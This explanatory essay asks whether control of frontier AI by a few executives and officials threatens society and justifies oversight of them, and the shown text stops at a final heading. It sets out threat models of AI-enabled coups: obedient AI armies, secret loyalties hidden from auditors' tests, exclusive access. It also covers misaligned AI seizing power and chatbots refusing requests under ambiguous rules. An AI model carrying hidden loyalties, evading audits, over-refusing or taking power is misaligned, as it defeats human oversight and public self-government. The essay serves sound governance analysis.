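# Does the Concentration of AI Power in a Few People Threaten Society, and Does the Threat Justify Overseeing Them?

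## The argument and the people it concerns

A handful of companies make the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. A few executives, founders and officials decide how to build those systems, what to train them to do and who may use them. Economists, technologists and some of the executives themselves have argued that this gives a few people too much power over everyone else, and that somebody should be able to check them. Others think that customers, competitors and ordinary law already check them, or that new rules would mostly protect the leading companies.

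The empirical question in this dispute is whether control of AI by a few people threatens society. The other question, which belongs to moral and political philosophy, is whether such a threat, if it exists, is what justifies overseeing these people. Someone can answer yes to either question and no to the other.

### Amodei and Gates on the power of AI executives

The worry predates the current AI systems. In October 2024, Fortune (2024) interviewed the economist Simon Johnson, a Nobel laureate who studies how democratic institutions affect prosperity. He thought giving too much power to a handful of billionaires would harm the public. A year later, the head of a leading AI company expressed much the same worry about himself.

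In November 2025 the CBS programme *60 Minutes* aired an interview with Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The interviewer, Anderson Cooper, remarked that nobody had voted for the changes AI would bring. Amodei agreed, and said he was "deeply uncomfortable" with a few companies and a few people making these decisions. Cooper asked who had elected him and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. "No one," Amodei replied. "Honestly, no one." Rogelberg (2025) reported in *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’* that Amodei gave this discomfort as one reason he has always favoured regulation. A clip of the exchange circulated again in late November 2026, and the conservative American site Townhall (2026) mistakenly dated the interview to that month.

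When CBS News aired *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*, Congress had passed no law requiring commercial AI developers to test their systems for safety. CBS News pointed out that this left the companies and their leaders largely to police themselves.

In his January 2026 essay "The Adolescence of Technology", Amodei warned of personal fortunes running into the trillions of dollars and the political influence they buy. In February he told the Indian investor and podcast host Nikhil Kamath that power in the industry had concentrated "almost overnight, almost by accident", and that there was "a certain randomness" to who ended up leading the companies. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort* (Angelo, 2026) reports both statements. If Amodei is right about the randomness, these leaders were running the companies that happened to grow, and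 nobody picked them to make decisions for everyone else.

Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, put the point more bluntly in an interview published by *The Economist* in December 2026. According to Hindustan Times, he named Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI, and said that history will be "stunned" by the extent of their authority. (The press reports quote only that word of the remark directly.) He also said that individual companies can no longer moderate the technology. Business Today added that he wants government to reassert its authority over the technology companies and sees a culture of impunity among their executives. He had been harsher in September, when, according to the episode description of The Ezra Klein Show's *Bill Gates’s Blunt Warning on A.I* (2026), he thought it "insane" to suppose the industry could regulate itself.

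Both men have an interest in the matter. Gates has conceded that he may be a flawed messenger, given his wealth and his past as an aggressive chief executive. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) recalled that a federal case ended in 2000 with a finding that Microsoft had repeatedly abused its monopoly while he was in charge. Gates answers that he knows the industry from the inside and no longer has a company's profits to protect. Amodei still has a company's profits to protect. When Anthropic publicised an AI-powered cyberattack in November 2025, Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, accused those raising the alarm of wanting "regulatory capture", meaning rules that suit the companies they are supposed to restrain. He thought they aimed to regulate freely available models out of existence. Even if that accusation is fair, it doesn't settle whether the warning about power is correct.

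### Controllers and what they decide

A *frontier developer* is a company that builds some of the most capable AI systems. Few companies qualify at any one time, and the list changes as the technology advances. The Turkish magazine Ekonomist, in *Bill Gates'ten yapay zeka uyarısı*, identified the companies Gates had in mind as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Musk's xAI, and reported his view that their decisions affect employment, national security and access to information. A worldwide list would also include Chinese laboratories.

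*AI power* is the ability to get things done, or to get others to act, that comes from deciding how to build, train, release or use AI systems. It overlaps with wealth but is not the same. An early investor who has sold her shares may be very rich and have no AI power, while a salaried researcher may have a lot. Amodei's January warning was mainly about money and what it buys in politics, while his February remark was about who runs the companies. Four kinds of decision give a person AI power.

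A developer trains a model on very large amounts of data, then trains it further towards the behaviour the developer wants. For Claude, Anthropic has written a kind of moral blueprint that it calls a constitution. Whoever has the final say over such a document influences how one product will answer a great many people on contested questions, and what it will refuse to do for them. Anthropic and a nonprofit, the Collective Intelligence Project, once brought together about 1,000 Americans to help revise the constitution. *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, published in the newsletter Obsolete, objects that the company alone decides whether to use what the public tells it, which makes the exercise little more than market research. Amodei has suggested that representative governments might one day have input into the document, but he would not give them that role today because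 he thinks legislatures are too slow.

A company that runs a model on its own servers decides who may use it, and can limit customers or cut them off. Anthropic cut off hackers, whom it believed China had backed, after finding them using Claude to spy on foreign governments and companies. A developer that publishes its model's weights (the numbers that training produces, which anyone with suitable hardware can use to run the model) permanently gives up this control, because it cannot recall the copies. LeCun's complaint was about these open models.

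Training frontier models takes very large numbers of specialised chips. When chips are scarce, suppliers affect who can build what by choosing their customers, and data-centre owners do so by choosing whose models to run. Governments can also forbid chip exports. Amodei favours refusing chips to authoritarian states, according to Cumhuriyet's *Anthropic'in CEO'su Amodei'den yapay zekanın gelişim hızına yönelik itiraf*, a Turkish report on a CBS interview he gave in September 2026.

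A company's actions include how fast it develops AI, when it releases products, which business partners it chooses and what it spends on politics. For example, in February 2026 Anthropic released Claude Cowork, with plug-ins for work such as sales and finance. By Angelo's account, the release set off a trillion-dollar fall in software shares. That month Anthropic also announced a $20 million donation to Public First Action, a political group that campaigns for AI regulation and opposes groups backed by investors in OpenAI.

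The chief executive of a frontier developer usually influences all of these except the supply of chips. Founders with enough votes can overrule a chief executive, as can a board willing to dismiss one. Some senior staff below them shape the training itself. For example, Amanda Askell, a philosopher at Anthropic, spends part of her time trying to teach Claude ethics. Outside the developers, the head of a chip supplier such as Nvidia influences where the hardware goes. So do heads of government, who can also buy systems for the state or, where the law allows, stop a company from releasing one.

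A *controller* is a person whose own decision can change what a leading AI system does, who gets it, or whether anyone builds it. An engineer who needs two colleagues to approve every change to the training data is not a controller, because she cannot make the decision on her own. If she could make the change alone and unnoticed, she would be one, whatever her job title. A president who can halt chip exports with a signature is also a controller. He can answer Cooper's question about who elected him, but his election does not by itself guarantee a check on that signature. Amodei raised a related worry in the September interview with CBS, in an exchange that Obsolete reproduces. He said that one government could abuse the technology as easily as one company could, and that he would prefer some joint oversight by several elected governments.

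*Power concentration* means that a small group can make decisions that bind or deeply affect everyone else, with few effective checks. Twelve people who decide everything do not meet this definition if a court, a legislature or a rival can readily stop them.

### The five steps

People who want oversight of the controllers seldom set out their reasoning in full. Reconstructed from what they say, it runs as follows.

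1. A few people control the leading AI systems.
2. The more capable AI becomes, the closer control of AI comes to control of society.
3. Control of that kind threatens everyone else.
4. A threat to others justifies oversight of the people who pose it.
5. Therefore the people who control the leading AI systems should be under oversight.

*Oversight* here means the standing ability of someone other than the controller to see, question and, if necessary, block or reverse the controller's decisions. It therefore excludes self-regulation, however sincere, and inquiries that a legislature improvises after a disaster.

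Step 1 is a factual claim about the present, and evidence such as voting rights, market shares and supply contracts bears on it.

Step 2, the *scaling claim*, is also factual, but it is a prediction and the most ambitious claim in the argument. A system that can do most human work is not automatically a means of ruling people, so a defender of the claim has to explain how capability would lead to political control. One possibility is that AI replaces the officials and soldiers whose cooperation rulers now need. In *My open letter to Congress about AI*, Gates offers some support for the first half of the claim, about capability. He calls the comparison with personal computers and the internet "totally misleading" and expects AI to become substantially better than people at most tasks soon. Anyone who thinks the comparison is good has much less reason to believe step 2.

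Step 3 mixes fact and value. Part of it concerns how likely people in this position are to do harm. They might do it deliberately through a *power grab*, which means gaining control of an institution by means its rules do not allow, or by removing the checks those rules provide. They might also build a *secret loyalty* into an AI system, which is a hidden disposition to serve a particular person or group against the system's stated purpose. Harm could also be unintended. Amodei has described Anthropic as under "an incredible amount of commercial pressure", and a company under such pressure may cut corners even if nobody there wants to.

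Step 3 includes a value judgment about what counts as a harm. Some political philosophers object to *domination*, which means being subject to another person's unchecked power to interfere in one's life, even if that person never uses it. If domination is itself a harm, step 3 follows almost immediately from steps 1 and 2 when checks are absent. If only actual injury counts, step 3 requires evidence about how controllers are likely to behave.

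Step 4 is the *threat ground*, the moral principle that the harm a controller might do to others is what justifies oversight. The principle is incomplete as worded, because a threat could hardly justify oversight that did nothing to reduce it or that created a worse threat in the overseer. Anyone who relies on step 4 therefore also needs some factual beliefs about how overseers behave. LeCun's charge of regulatory capture and Amodei's fear of a single abusive government both concern that behavior.

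Step 5, the conclusion, is a moral claim about what ought to happen, and it can hold even if some of its premises are false. If step 2 is false, AI may be just one more important industry, but such industries can still need oversight. Aircraft makers do not control society, yet few people conclude that aviation needs no inspectors. If step 4 is false or irrelevant, one might still hold that people who make decisions for everyone owe everyone a say, however well they decide. Cooper raised this concern when he asked Amodei who had authorised him, rather than what damage he might do. Amodei has used the same language, telling CNN in September 2026 that the technology "belongs to all of us", as reported in International Business Times' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Tells CNN's Anderson Cooper He Fears AI*.

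Gates's case only partly fits the five steps. He stresses the dangers of cyberattacks, biological weapons and lost jobs. Outsiders who misuse a model would cause the first two, and ordinary commercial success could cause the third without any controller seizing anything. A person could share all three fears, trust Amodei, Altman and Musk entirely, and still want the government to step in.

On the opposing side, Townhall argued that no one elected Amodei or Altman and no one should have. In its view, they answer to the market, which punishes bad risks, and to a government whose job is to regulate the effects of what they build. This mostly denies the "few effective checks" part of the definition of power concentration. Chakravorti (2026), in *AI agents are agreeing and acting*, would at least not rely on the executives to check themselves, because he thinks they lack the incentive to do so.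 The Townhall column also allows that democracy belongs in decisions about who holds power and how far that power reaches. What that principle implies for AI depends heavily on the scaling claim. The column's case for leaving AI to the market holds if control of AI remains control of a product, but if it becomes control of society, the column's own principle would put it to the voters.

### Overseeing a person, a company or a system

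Calls for "AI oversight" can refer to three different things, and the five steps concern only one of them.

Oversight of a *person* limits what an individual may do alone. For example, a rule could bar any executive from changing a model's training instructions without a second, independent signature.

Overseeing a company limits the organisation, but not necessarily the people who run it. Cumhuriyet reported that Amodei, in his September interview with CBS, proposed placing third-party evaluators with every frontier model developer. These evaluators might learn a lot about a company's safety practices but very little about who inside it gave an order. In the Microsoft case, too, the finding was against the company, and Gates stayed on its board until 2020.

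Oversight of an *AI system* limits the software. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, for instance, stress-tests each new version of Claude to find out what damage it could do, according to CBS News. Such work can protect the public from a model that misbehaves, but much less from a controller whose model does exactly what he wants. A technique that makes a system more obedient may add to the power of whoever instructs it.

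## Theories of how control of AI could become control of society

The usual explanation of how control of AI systems could become control of other people starts from the fact that rulers cannot do everything themselves.

### Rulers and the people who can refuse them

Anyone who governs a country needs soldiers and police to enforce orders, officials to carry them out, and workers to produce what the state taxes. All of these people can refuse. Soldiers can decline to fire on a crowd, officials can delay an order or leak it to a newspaper, and workers can strike. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse point out in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that even a dictator depends on a coalition of supporters to run the state and put down uprisings, and that dissatisfied supporters can abandon or overthrow him.

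Large projects and companies face the same limit. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and Amazon needs 1.5 million to operate, according to *Extreme power concentration*, a profile by Rose Hadshar for the career advice group 80,000 Hours. Someone with plans on that scale has to convince many people that the plans are good, or at least tolerable.

If AI systems could do all of this work and did whatever the ruler told them, reluctant soldiers would no longer matter, because machines would do the enforcing, and a strike would achieve little if nobody needed the strikers. In the AXRP podcast episode *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson, who studies the subject at the research institute Forethought, mentions a military regime in Ghana that returned the country to more democratic government because of widespread discontent. He thinks that a regime that could replace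 uncooperative citizens with machines might not have to give way.

Needing many people's cooperation can greatly restrain a plotter, as a calculation with made-up numbers illustrates. Suppose a plot needs N people, a single refusal ruins it, and each person independently refuses with probability 1%. The chance that nobody refuses is 0.99^N, which is about 90% for 10 people and about 0.004% for 1,000.

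The odds change if the 1,000 people are replaced with 1,000 copies of one AI model. The copies have had the same training, so if one would carry out the order, the rest very probably would too. Whether they refuse is therefore roughly a single decision, and the plot goes ahead about 99% of the time however many copies take part. This is only approximate because copies can differ a little in their instructions and in what they have seen. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) makes the general point that systems which share a model, data or instructions may make correlated errors.

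Human refusal is a weaker safeguard than the comparison suggests. One refusal may be enough to stop a secret plot, because a whistleblower can expose it. But if each of 1,000 soldiers has a 1% chance of refusing an order, about ten will refuse, and a commander can usually manage without those ten.

People's refusals aren't independent either. Davidson relies on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which argues that soldiers in a coup do what they expect other soldiers to do, because they want to avoid bloodshed and end up on the winning side. Plotters therefore seize the radio station and announce that they have already won. If nobody contradicts them, a minority of the army can take over a country even though most soldiers preferred the old government. Plotters who depend on human soldiers have to create that expectation during the coup and may fail, whereas a person who decides how to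 train an AI army could settle its loyalties years earlier.

Correlation can also work against the ruler. If training makes a model refuse to take part in a coup, every copy refuses, and he has no army for the coup. Reliable refusal by one model might be a better safeguard than the individual consciences of a thousand soldiers. But he may be able to keep rewording the order. If each version had an independent 10% chance of getting past the model (again an invented figure), 22 attempts would give him a 90% chance of succeeding at least once.

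### Three risk factors for AI-enabled coups

In April 2025 Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar turned these ideas into a detailed threat model in *AI-Enabled Coups*, published by Forethought. It concerns AI that outperforms the best human experts at the skills most useful for seizing power, such as weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion and hacking, and that can control robots that could replace soldiers. *AI-Enabled Coups* acknowledges that the systems of early 2025 fell far short of this. It estimates that by 2030 an AI company could probably afford to run millions or billions of copies of a human-level system, if each copy needed no more computation than a human brain. It identifies three risk factors: AI workforces loyal to an institution's leader, secret loyalties, and exclusive access to the strongest capabilities.

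A leader might openly obtain a loyal AI workforce. Forethought does not expect AI systems to obey leaders unconditionally by default, since lawyers, legislators and the public will want them to follow the law, especially in the armed forces. But leaders already have authority and can offer respectable arguments for more obedience. In one of Forethought's scenarios, an army buys robot soldiers during a confrontation with a rival country. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles which takes priority when they conflict. In another, a company builds an AI engineer that will follow any legal instruction, because managers have argued that further ethical limits would hurt productivity.

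A better rule is hard to write because heads of state have legitimate authority over armies, and because in a constitutional crisis the authorities themselves disagree about what the law is. Davidson told the podcast AXRP that American soldiers are loyal to the Constitution, and that a president who wanted their help in a coup would be very unlikely to get it. He said the spirit of the Constitution is also clearly against a robot army that does whatever the president wants, but its drafters never considered the possibility, and he could not be confident that the text forbids it.

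A secret loyalty is a different kind of danger because the institution using the AI system does not know about it. The system may serve its users or the public faithfully almost all the time, and act for somebody else only when there is a chance to help them. Forethought compares such a system to a human spy, and considers an executive at a leading developer the most likely beneficiary, though an official, a senior employee or a foreign government might also try to create a secret loyalty.

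Developers increasingly use AI to build AI, so a secretly loyal model could pass its loyalty on to the models it helped to create, and a later generation might design weapons or run part of a ministry. An army that carefully tested its finished robots might miss a loyalty introduced years earlier in a model that helped to design them. Auditors might also have weaker AI than the company they were auditing, or too little access to its models and training data.

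Researchers have already trained models to conceal an objective, so the idea has some experimental basis. But those deceptions were simple and easy to discover. Forethought judged in 2025 that secretly building a hidden loyalty into a prominent system would have been very difficult at the time. It expects more capable AI to make this easier, but also expects detection to improve.

On the AXRP podcast, Davidson described several practical obstacles to building secret loyalties into an AI model. Someone might invent a new test five years later and try it on a stored copy of the model. Training records might survive, and curious employees might run their own tests. An army would also use hundreds of AI systems for different equipment, so loyalty in one general-purpose model might never reach the weapons. A president who openly demands obedient machines has nothing to hide, so he avoids all of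 these problems.

Exclusive access means one person or a small group has far stronger AI than anyone else. Forethought expects the number of leading developers to shrink as training costs rise, and perhaps as governments merge projects for security reasons. It also expects access to narrow inside each developer. The most dangerous capabilities will probably be off limits to the public and most staff, while a chief executive may be able to insist on unrestricted use. Once AI can do AI research, developers will also need fewer human researchers, who are now best placed to notice what the strongest models can do.

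The risk factors can reinforce one another. A chief executive whose research AI obeyed him openly could order it to make the next model secretly loyal to him. Someone with exclusive access to superior hacking ability might take over the state's robots, particularly if one developer's AI had designed most of them and they shared the same flaws. When the AXRP host, Daniel Filan, suggested that a mix of AI systems with different loyalties would make a coup harder, Davidson replied that control of 10% might be enough if the other 90% did nothing in a crisis, like the soldiers who stay in barracks in Singh's account of coups.

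They are not equally convincing on their own. Davidson thinks a head of state could carry out a coup with openly loyal military AI and no other advantage, because the strategy is obvious and needs no brilliant adviser. He is much less sure that exclusive access alone would be enough. Whoever had it would have to quickly and secretly design and build weapons capable of defeating an existing army, which assumes much more about what superintelligent AI can do.

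### Economic and informational routes

80,000 Hours is concerned with a more extreme outcome than a coup, in which a handful of people make all the important decisions about the future. Seizing one government would not be enough, since no government today makes all such decisions. The profile describes three routes that could combine. One is power grabs, through largely the same mechanisms that Forethought describes. The others are economic forces and *epistemic interference*, which damages people's ability to understand what is happening and act together in response.

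In the economic route, AI companies would gain influence over governments by supplying nearly all public revenue. Governments have a selfish reason to keep citizens healthy and reasonably content, because such people work more productively, pay more tax and rebel less. This reason would disappear if the money came from AI companies instead. Forethought compares this to the "resource curse", the tendency of governments that live on revenue from natural resources to become less accountable to their people. Elections could continue while officials listened more and more to the companies. Nobody would have to break a law, so rules against power grabs would not help much.

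More radically, one company or country could become richer than the rest of the world combined. Employers worldwide spend roughly $50 trillion a year on human labour, and a monopolist whose AI could do most of that work might collect a large part of that sum. But 80,000 Hours notes that the leader could outgrow everyone else this way only if it started with more than half of world output, gave up some of the gains from trade and stopped its technology from leaking. Its profile calls the economic routes speculative.

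Epistemic interference could occur through the AI advisers that people rely on to make sense of the world. Their advice may subtly favour the company that built them, either because the company intended it or because nobody checked. Rapid change would favour people with the best AI systems, who might be the only ones able to keep up. A company could also lobby every legislator individually, with tailored arguments and offers of help with re-election. 80,000 Hours regards epistemic interference as the least-studied route to control and doubts that it would be enough by itself.

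Influence over knowledge and public stories may be the route to control of society that is closest to what AI can do now. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) distinguishes economic, epistemic (knowledge), narrative (public stories), authoritative and physical power, and finds that AI's present power is clearest in the epistemic and narrative kinds. Coups depend mainly on physical force, so the most dramatic scenarios rely on kinds of AI power that are less observable today.

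### How a small lead could grow

Exclusive access would not last long if competitors caught up quickly. Whether a lead widens depends on how AI capability grows. A second calculation with invented numbers illustrates this, assuming that the follower reaches every level of capability exactly four months after the leader.

If capability grows exponentially, a leader who stays four months ahead of a follower is always more capable by the same ratio. With a doubling every four months, for example, the leader is always twice as capable. The ratio rises over time if capability instead grows in proportion to 1/(T − t), where t is the present date and T is a future date at which the formula becomes infinite. When the leader is 12 months from T, the follower has the capability the leader had 16 months before T, so the ratio is 16/12, or 1.33 to 1. When the leader is 1 month from T, the follower has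 the capability the leader had 5 months before T, and the ratio is 5 to 1.

| Leader's distance from T | Leader's advantage, exponential growth | Leader's advantage, growth as 1/(T − t) |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 2 to 1 | 1.33 to 1 |
| 4 months | 2 to 1 | 2 to 1 |
| 2 months | 2 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| 1 month | 2 to 1 | 5 to 1 |

No real quantity becomes infinite, so the formula can describe at most a limited period in which the growth rate keeps rising. MacAskill and Moorhouse make the same argument about economies. They write that if growth is faster than exponential, a small initial lead becomes proportionally larger even when everyone is on the same trajectory. In their toy example, each economy grows as e^(t²) and the leader is one unit of time ahead. The leader's economy is about 20 times the follower's at t = 1 and about 150 times at t = 2.

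The reason to expect such growth is that AI can speed up research, including research on AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that total research effort worldwide grows by less than 5% a year, while the total cognitive work that AI systems can do is growing more than 500 times as fast as the human total. Once AI does about as much research as humans do, total effort would start to grow far faster. This is a good argument for a sharp acceleration, but not for a growth rate that keeps rising, because further improvements may become harder to find. 80,000 Hours accepts that the feedback from automated AI research may be weak, in which case no developer could build up and keep a large lead.

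The example also assumes that the follower stays four months behind. If copying, hiring or theft cut the delay to one month, the leader would have twice the follower's capability one month before T, instead of five times. Even a leader with five times the capability, however one measures that, would not necessarily have five times the power.

### Intelligence without authority

Some critics would reject the inference from capability to power. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that a system's effective power depends on its cognitive ability, its autonomy, the resources it can use, the authority people have delegated to it, its coordination with others, and the institutions and controls around it. They write power as a function of these variables but do not claim to know its form. A mediocre model that a power grid depends on may have more influence than a brilliant one that has no tools and whose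 answers nobody acts on. On this view, a rise in test scores does not by itself bring anyone closer to controlling society.

Defenders of the scaling claim can answer that the people in question already have most of the other things they would need. A president has legal authority and an army, and the head of a frontier developer has money, computing power and millions of customers. Neither has a large workforce that never objects, but AI might provide one.

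Filan asked Davidson on AXRP why arms manufacturers, which have long made extremely powerful weapons, have not used them to take over. Davidson knew of no case in which one had. He suggested that the manufacturers need soldiers to operate the weapons, that the soldiers are committed to the rule of law, and that the firms would have to conspire because armies buy from several of them. Fully autonomous weapons would make the soldiers unnecessary, and if one developer's AI ended up designing most military systems, firms would not need to conspire.

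The answer works, but it changes the claim. The claim is now that more capable AI would increase the power of people who already have authority and resources. Legislators or courts could reduce that power by withholding authority, without making any AI system less intelligent.

### Physical, legal and organisational bottlenecks

Even a ruler with the necessary authority may need a long time to put AI to work. According to *Grounded Scaling* (2026), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists who wrote "AI as Normal Technology", expect AI to spread much as earlier general-purpose technologies did, at a pace that institutions and regulation control. If they are right, models could improve rapidly while ministries and armies took many years to entrust them with anything important, and other people would have time to notice and respond.

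MacAskill and Moorhouse accept part of this. They expect AI to speed up mathematics and computer science more than drug development, which needs slow and expensive experiments. Institutional timetables can also cause delays that greater intelligence in the laboratory would not shorten. In the United States, nearly a month passed between the final trial results for the Pfizer-BioNTech Covid vaccine and a key meeting of the regulator's advisers, possibly because the regulator must announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead.

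*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) lists some opposing views without adopting them. Purely digital routes might avoid physical obstacles, manipulating people might bypass institutional safeguards, and automated laboratories might shorten experiments. These are mainly arguments about catastrophe, and causing a catastrophe takes much less than governing a country. *Grounded Scaling* grants that institutions slow adoption but predicts that AI agents will improve abruptly once their working environments let them check results reliably. It says that smooth improvement would be evidence against this prediction.

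Slow institutions also have a drawback, because they delay the people who are supposed to check a controller as well as the controller himself. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare a tenfold acceleration of technology to a century in which everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Courts, legislatures and elections would keep roughly their present timetables, while one person with good AI advice can decide in an afternoon.

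Bottlenecks would most hinder someone trying to build an army in secret or outgrow the world economy, because both require factories, materials and many robots. They would be less of an obstacle to a head of state who can order ministries to adopt an AI system. A head of state would still have to wait for procurement, though military rivalry might speed it up.

### Rivals and wide access

A ruler or company with powerful AI might still face opponents who also have it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) expects capabilities that only a few rich developers can afford at first to spread slowly to others as algorithms and chips improve. Running a model also takes much less computing power than training it. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) adds that models spread at little cost once developers release the weights or the know-how gets out. 80,000 Hours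 points out that people who have power today, including voters and the media, will try hard to keep it. Forethought itself agrees that a small group would find it hard to take over a country if everyone had the same capabilities.

One weakness in this objection is that slow diffusion offers little protection if the decisive events take a few months. Under the faster-than-exponential growth described earlier, the leader's advantage could be greatest during those months.

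Having the same software also does not give people the same power. Davidson told AXRP that if a president controls the military's robots, nobody else can simply install their own AI on them. An opponent's AI can analyse and recommend, but it has no legal authority to act. Computing power also matters, because someone who can run one copy of a model is no match for someone who can run a million.

Wide access to capable AI is a weak safeguard against a head of state who already has an obedient army. It is a stronger safeguard against a company, whose plans may fail if outsiders can find secret loyalties in its AI systems or repel its cyberattacks. Several developers of similar strength could examine one another's systems, and an army could buy AI from more than one of them.

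### Whether the AI would hand over power

An AI system able to outmanoeuvre a government could presumably outmanoeuvre the person who deployed it. Researchers call a system *misaligned* if it does not reliably pursue the goals its makers or users intend. If someone used misaligned AI to seize power, the AI might end up in control instead. 80,000 Hours notes that fear of this could deter such an attempt, and could also slow the adoption of AI generally.

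Filan raised a stronger version of this objection in the AXRP interview. He argued that a company that succeeds in training a secretly loyal model has learned that AI can hide its goals, so it should worry that the model is hiding others. He also asked whether executives of AI companies, who seem to live comfortably, would accept even a 5% chance of handing the world to a machine. Davidson answered that a model able to deceive isn't necessarily inclined to, and that the company might have much better tests than outsiders do. A model trained to pass the outsiders' tests could still fail internal ones it had never seen. He conceded that a plotter would probably need to spread the system faster than a cautious company would, and that real worry about misalignment would make such a company hesitate.

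Deterrence works only on people who recognise the danger. A ruler who wrongly believed that his AI was loyal would go ahead with a coup, and Forethought thinks it might well succeed for a time before the AI took power for itself. Everyone else would still have lost control of society, though not strictly through the ruler's control of AI, because he never had it.

Progress on alignment would not remove the problem, since an AI army that reliably obeys one man is aligned with him. Davidson accepted that if everyone knew alignment was solved, fear of misaligned AI would no longer restrain power-seekers, and the risk of a coup would rise.

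### The assumptions behind the scaling claim

The scaling claim suggests that each gain in capability brings control of AI a little closer to control of society. The argument about refusal suggests something closer to a threshold, where capability could rise for years with little effect on who holds power and then matter a great deal. If AI can do nine-tenths of an army's work, the people who do the remaining tenth can still stop the army by refusing to work. They might even gain leverage for a while, since 80,000 Hours acknowledges that human work could become more valuable where it is the last bottleneck.

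For the coup scenarios to work, AI must be able to do the jobs, including physical ones, of the people who could stop a coup by refusing to take part. Institutions must give AI those jobs, unless someone has a large enough lead in AI to build a rival force. The AI systems must obey whoever controls them even when the orders are illegal. And nobody else can have both comparable AI and the authority to use it in time to stop the coup.

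Whether AI can do the jobs depends only on its capability, but the other conditions depend largely on what armies, legislatures and developers decide. Someone who expects AI to surpass human experts within a few years can therefore still reject the scaling claim, if they also expect armies to keep human soldiers and developers to build systems that refuse illegal orders. The economic route requires that AI replace most paid work, that few people own the AI, and that governments fail to redistribute the proceeds, but it doesn't require a coup or lawbreaking.

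A head of state could meet the conditions for a coup more easily than a company executive could. He already commands an army and can argue publicly that its machines should obey him, so he needs neither a technical lead nor machines that are secretly loyal to him. The executive needs either a secret loyalty that goes undetected through years of outside testing or a technical lead large enough to defeat a state. Davidson is most worried about countries that are already fairly autocratic, such as China and Russia, where he thinks the rulers have completed at least half of the steps without AI.

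## Whether a threat to others is the right ground for oversight

The threat-based argument for overseeing a few people who could use AI to control everyone else is that they might do harm. But some people object to unchecked power even when its holder is sure to use it well. Others think everyone has a right to take part in decisions made for everyone, or point out that governments have long regulated private businesses that the public cannot do without.

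These reasons often favour the same measures, but they need different evidence and lead to different conclusions about whether controllers of good character should be exempt from oversight and when oversight should stop.

### Harm and the risk of harm

John Stuart Mill, in *On Liberty* (1859), argued that society may exercise power over people against their will only "to prevent harm to others". He applied this limit to social pressure as well as legal penalties.

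Critics of AI executives mostly worry about harm that has not happened yet, so Mill's harm principle has to cover risk. Mill wrote that liberty does not protect conduct that does definite damage to others or poses a "definite risk of damage." But he denied that harm is always a good enough reason to interfere. Someone who wins a competitive examination, for example, harms the losers, and nobody should stop him. So society has to ask whether preventing a harm is worth what would be lost by interfering.

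A simple way to do this is to compare the expected benefit of oversight with its cost. Oversight passes the test when

(reduction in the probability of harm) × (size of the harm) > cost of oversight.

Suppose a power grab would do $50 trillion of damage, and an inspectorate would cost $100 billion over ten years, including the delays it caused. These numbers are invented, and putting a price on the loss of self-government is contentious. If the inspectorate cut the ten-year chance of a power grab from 2% to 1%, the expected benefit would be 1% of $50 trillion, or $500 billion, which is five times the cost. If it cut the chance from 0.02% to 0.01%, the benefit would be $5 billion, a twentieth of the cost. The benefit would equal the cost if the inspectorate cut the chance by 0.2 percentage points, or 1 in 500.

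Nobody knows whether the true figure is above or below 1 in 500. Insurers can estimate the risk of a house fire because houses burn every day, but nobody has used AI to take over a country, so there are no past cases to count. Two careful people's estimates can easily differ by a factor of 100, and they can then reach opposite conclusions under the same rule.

The rule still helps in some ways. It accounts for overseers who achieve nothing or misuse their position, because either would make oversight reduce the probability by less. It also shows that a threat to others can justify cheap oversight on thin evidence, while expensive oversight needs much better evidence. For example, a duty to report major training decisions to an outside body might cost only $1 billion, and would then be worthwhile if it cut the probability by 1 in 50,000.

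### Domination and the kindly master

The philosopher Philip Pettit defends a "republican" idea of freedom, named after the Roman republic. In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, Pettit (2024) argues that a slave with a kind master who never interferes is still unfree, because he can do as he likes only while the master lets him. An employee whose boss can fire her at will is in a similar position, even if the boss wishes he did not have this power. Amodei's discomfort about his own power would therefore make no difference to whether the rest of us are free.

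One agent dominates another in a choice to the extent that it can interfere at will, with little difficulty or danger. Interference includes removing an option, penalizing it or lying about it. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) gives the example of an employer who could dismiss a worker for speaking about the government but lets her say what she wants at election time, so that she speaks only with the employer's permission.

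Pettit's standard for protecting basic liberties such as speech, association and movement is the "eyeball test", which doesn't require perfect protection against every such power. People have enough protection when they can look one another in the eye without good reason to fear or defer to anyone because of that person's power to interfere. Law, social norms or the prospect of disgrace may each provide enough protection.

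AI companies already have some power of this kind over their users. In *Automatic Authorities*, Lazar (2024) points out that a chatbot removes an option when it refuses a request, often by applying an ambiguous rule automatically and without appeal. He accepts that such rules are partly for safety, but thinks companies also use the model to govern its users. He judges how much such power matters by how strongly it affects a person, how much of her life it covers and how many people are subject to it. Refusing to draw a celebrity has little effect on anyone, but shifting each voter's opinion by a fraction of a percent could decide a close election.

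In *Digital Domination*, the political philosopher Ugur Aytac similarly argues that social media companies, because they partly set the terms of public debate, can interfere arbitrarily with what people do as citizens. A 2025 paper on AI with the same main title argues that power can make people unfree even when no one uses it, and that individuals should have some "counter-control" over algorithms and the companies behind them.

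Niko Kolodny, another philosopher, thinks Pettit misdescribes what is wrong with the kindly master, and that the slave's real complaint is that he ranks below another person. Pettit reports that Kolodny thinks only individual people can be someone's superiors in this sense, and only within a genuine relationship. A user's complaint would then be against Altman rather than OpenAI, and it is doubtful that Altman has a relationship with someone he will never meet. Pettit's account fits this case better because under it a company can dominate people, and the parties don't have to know each other.

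### Democratic authority

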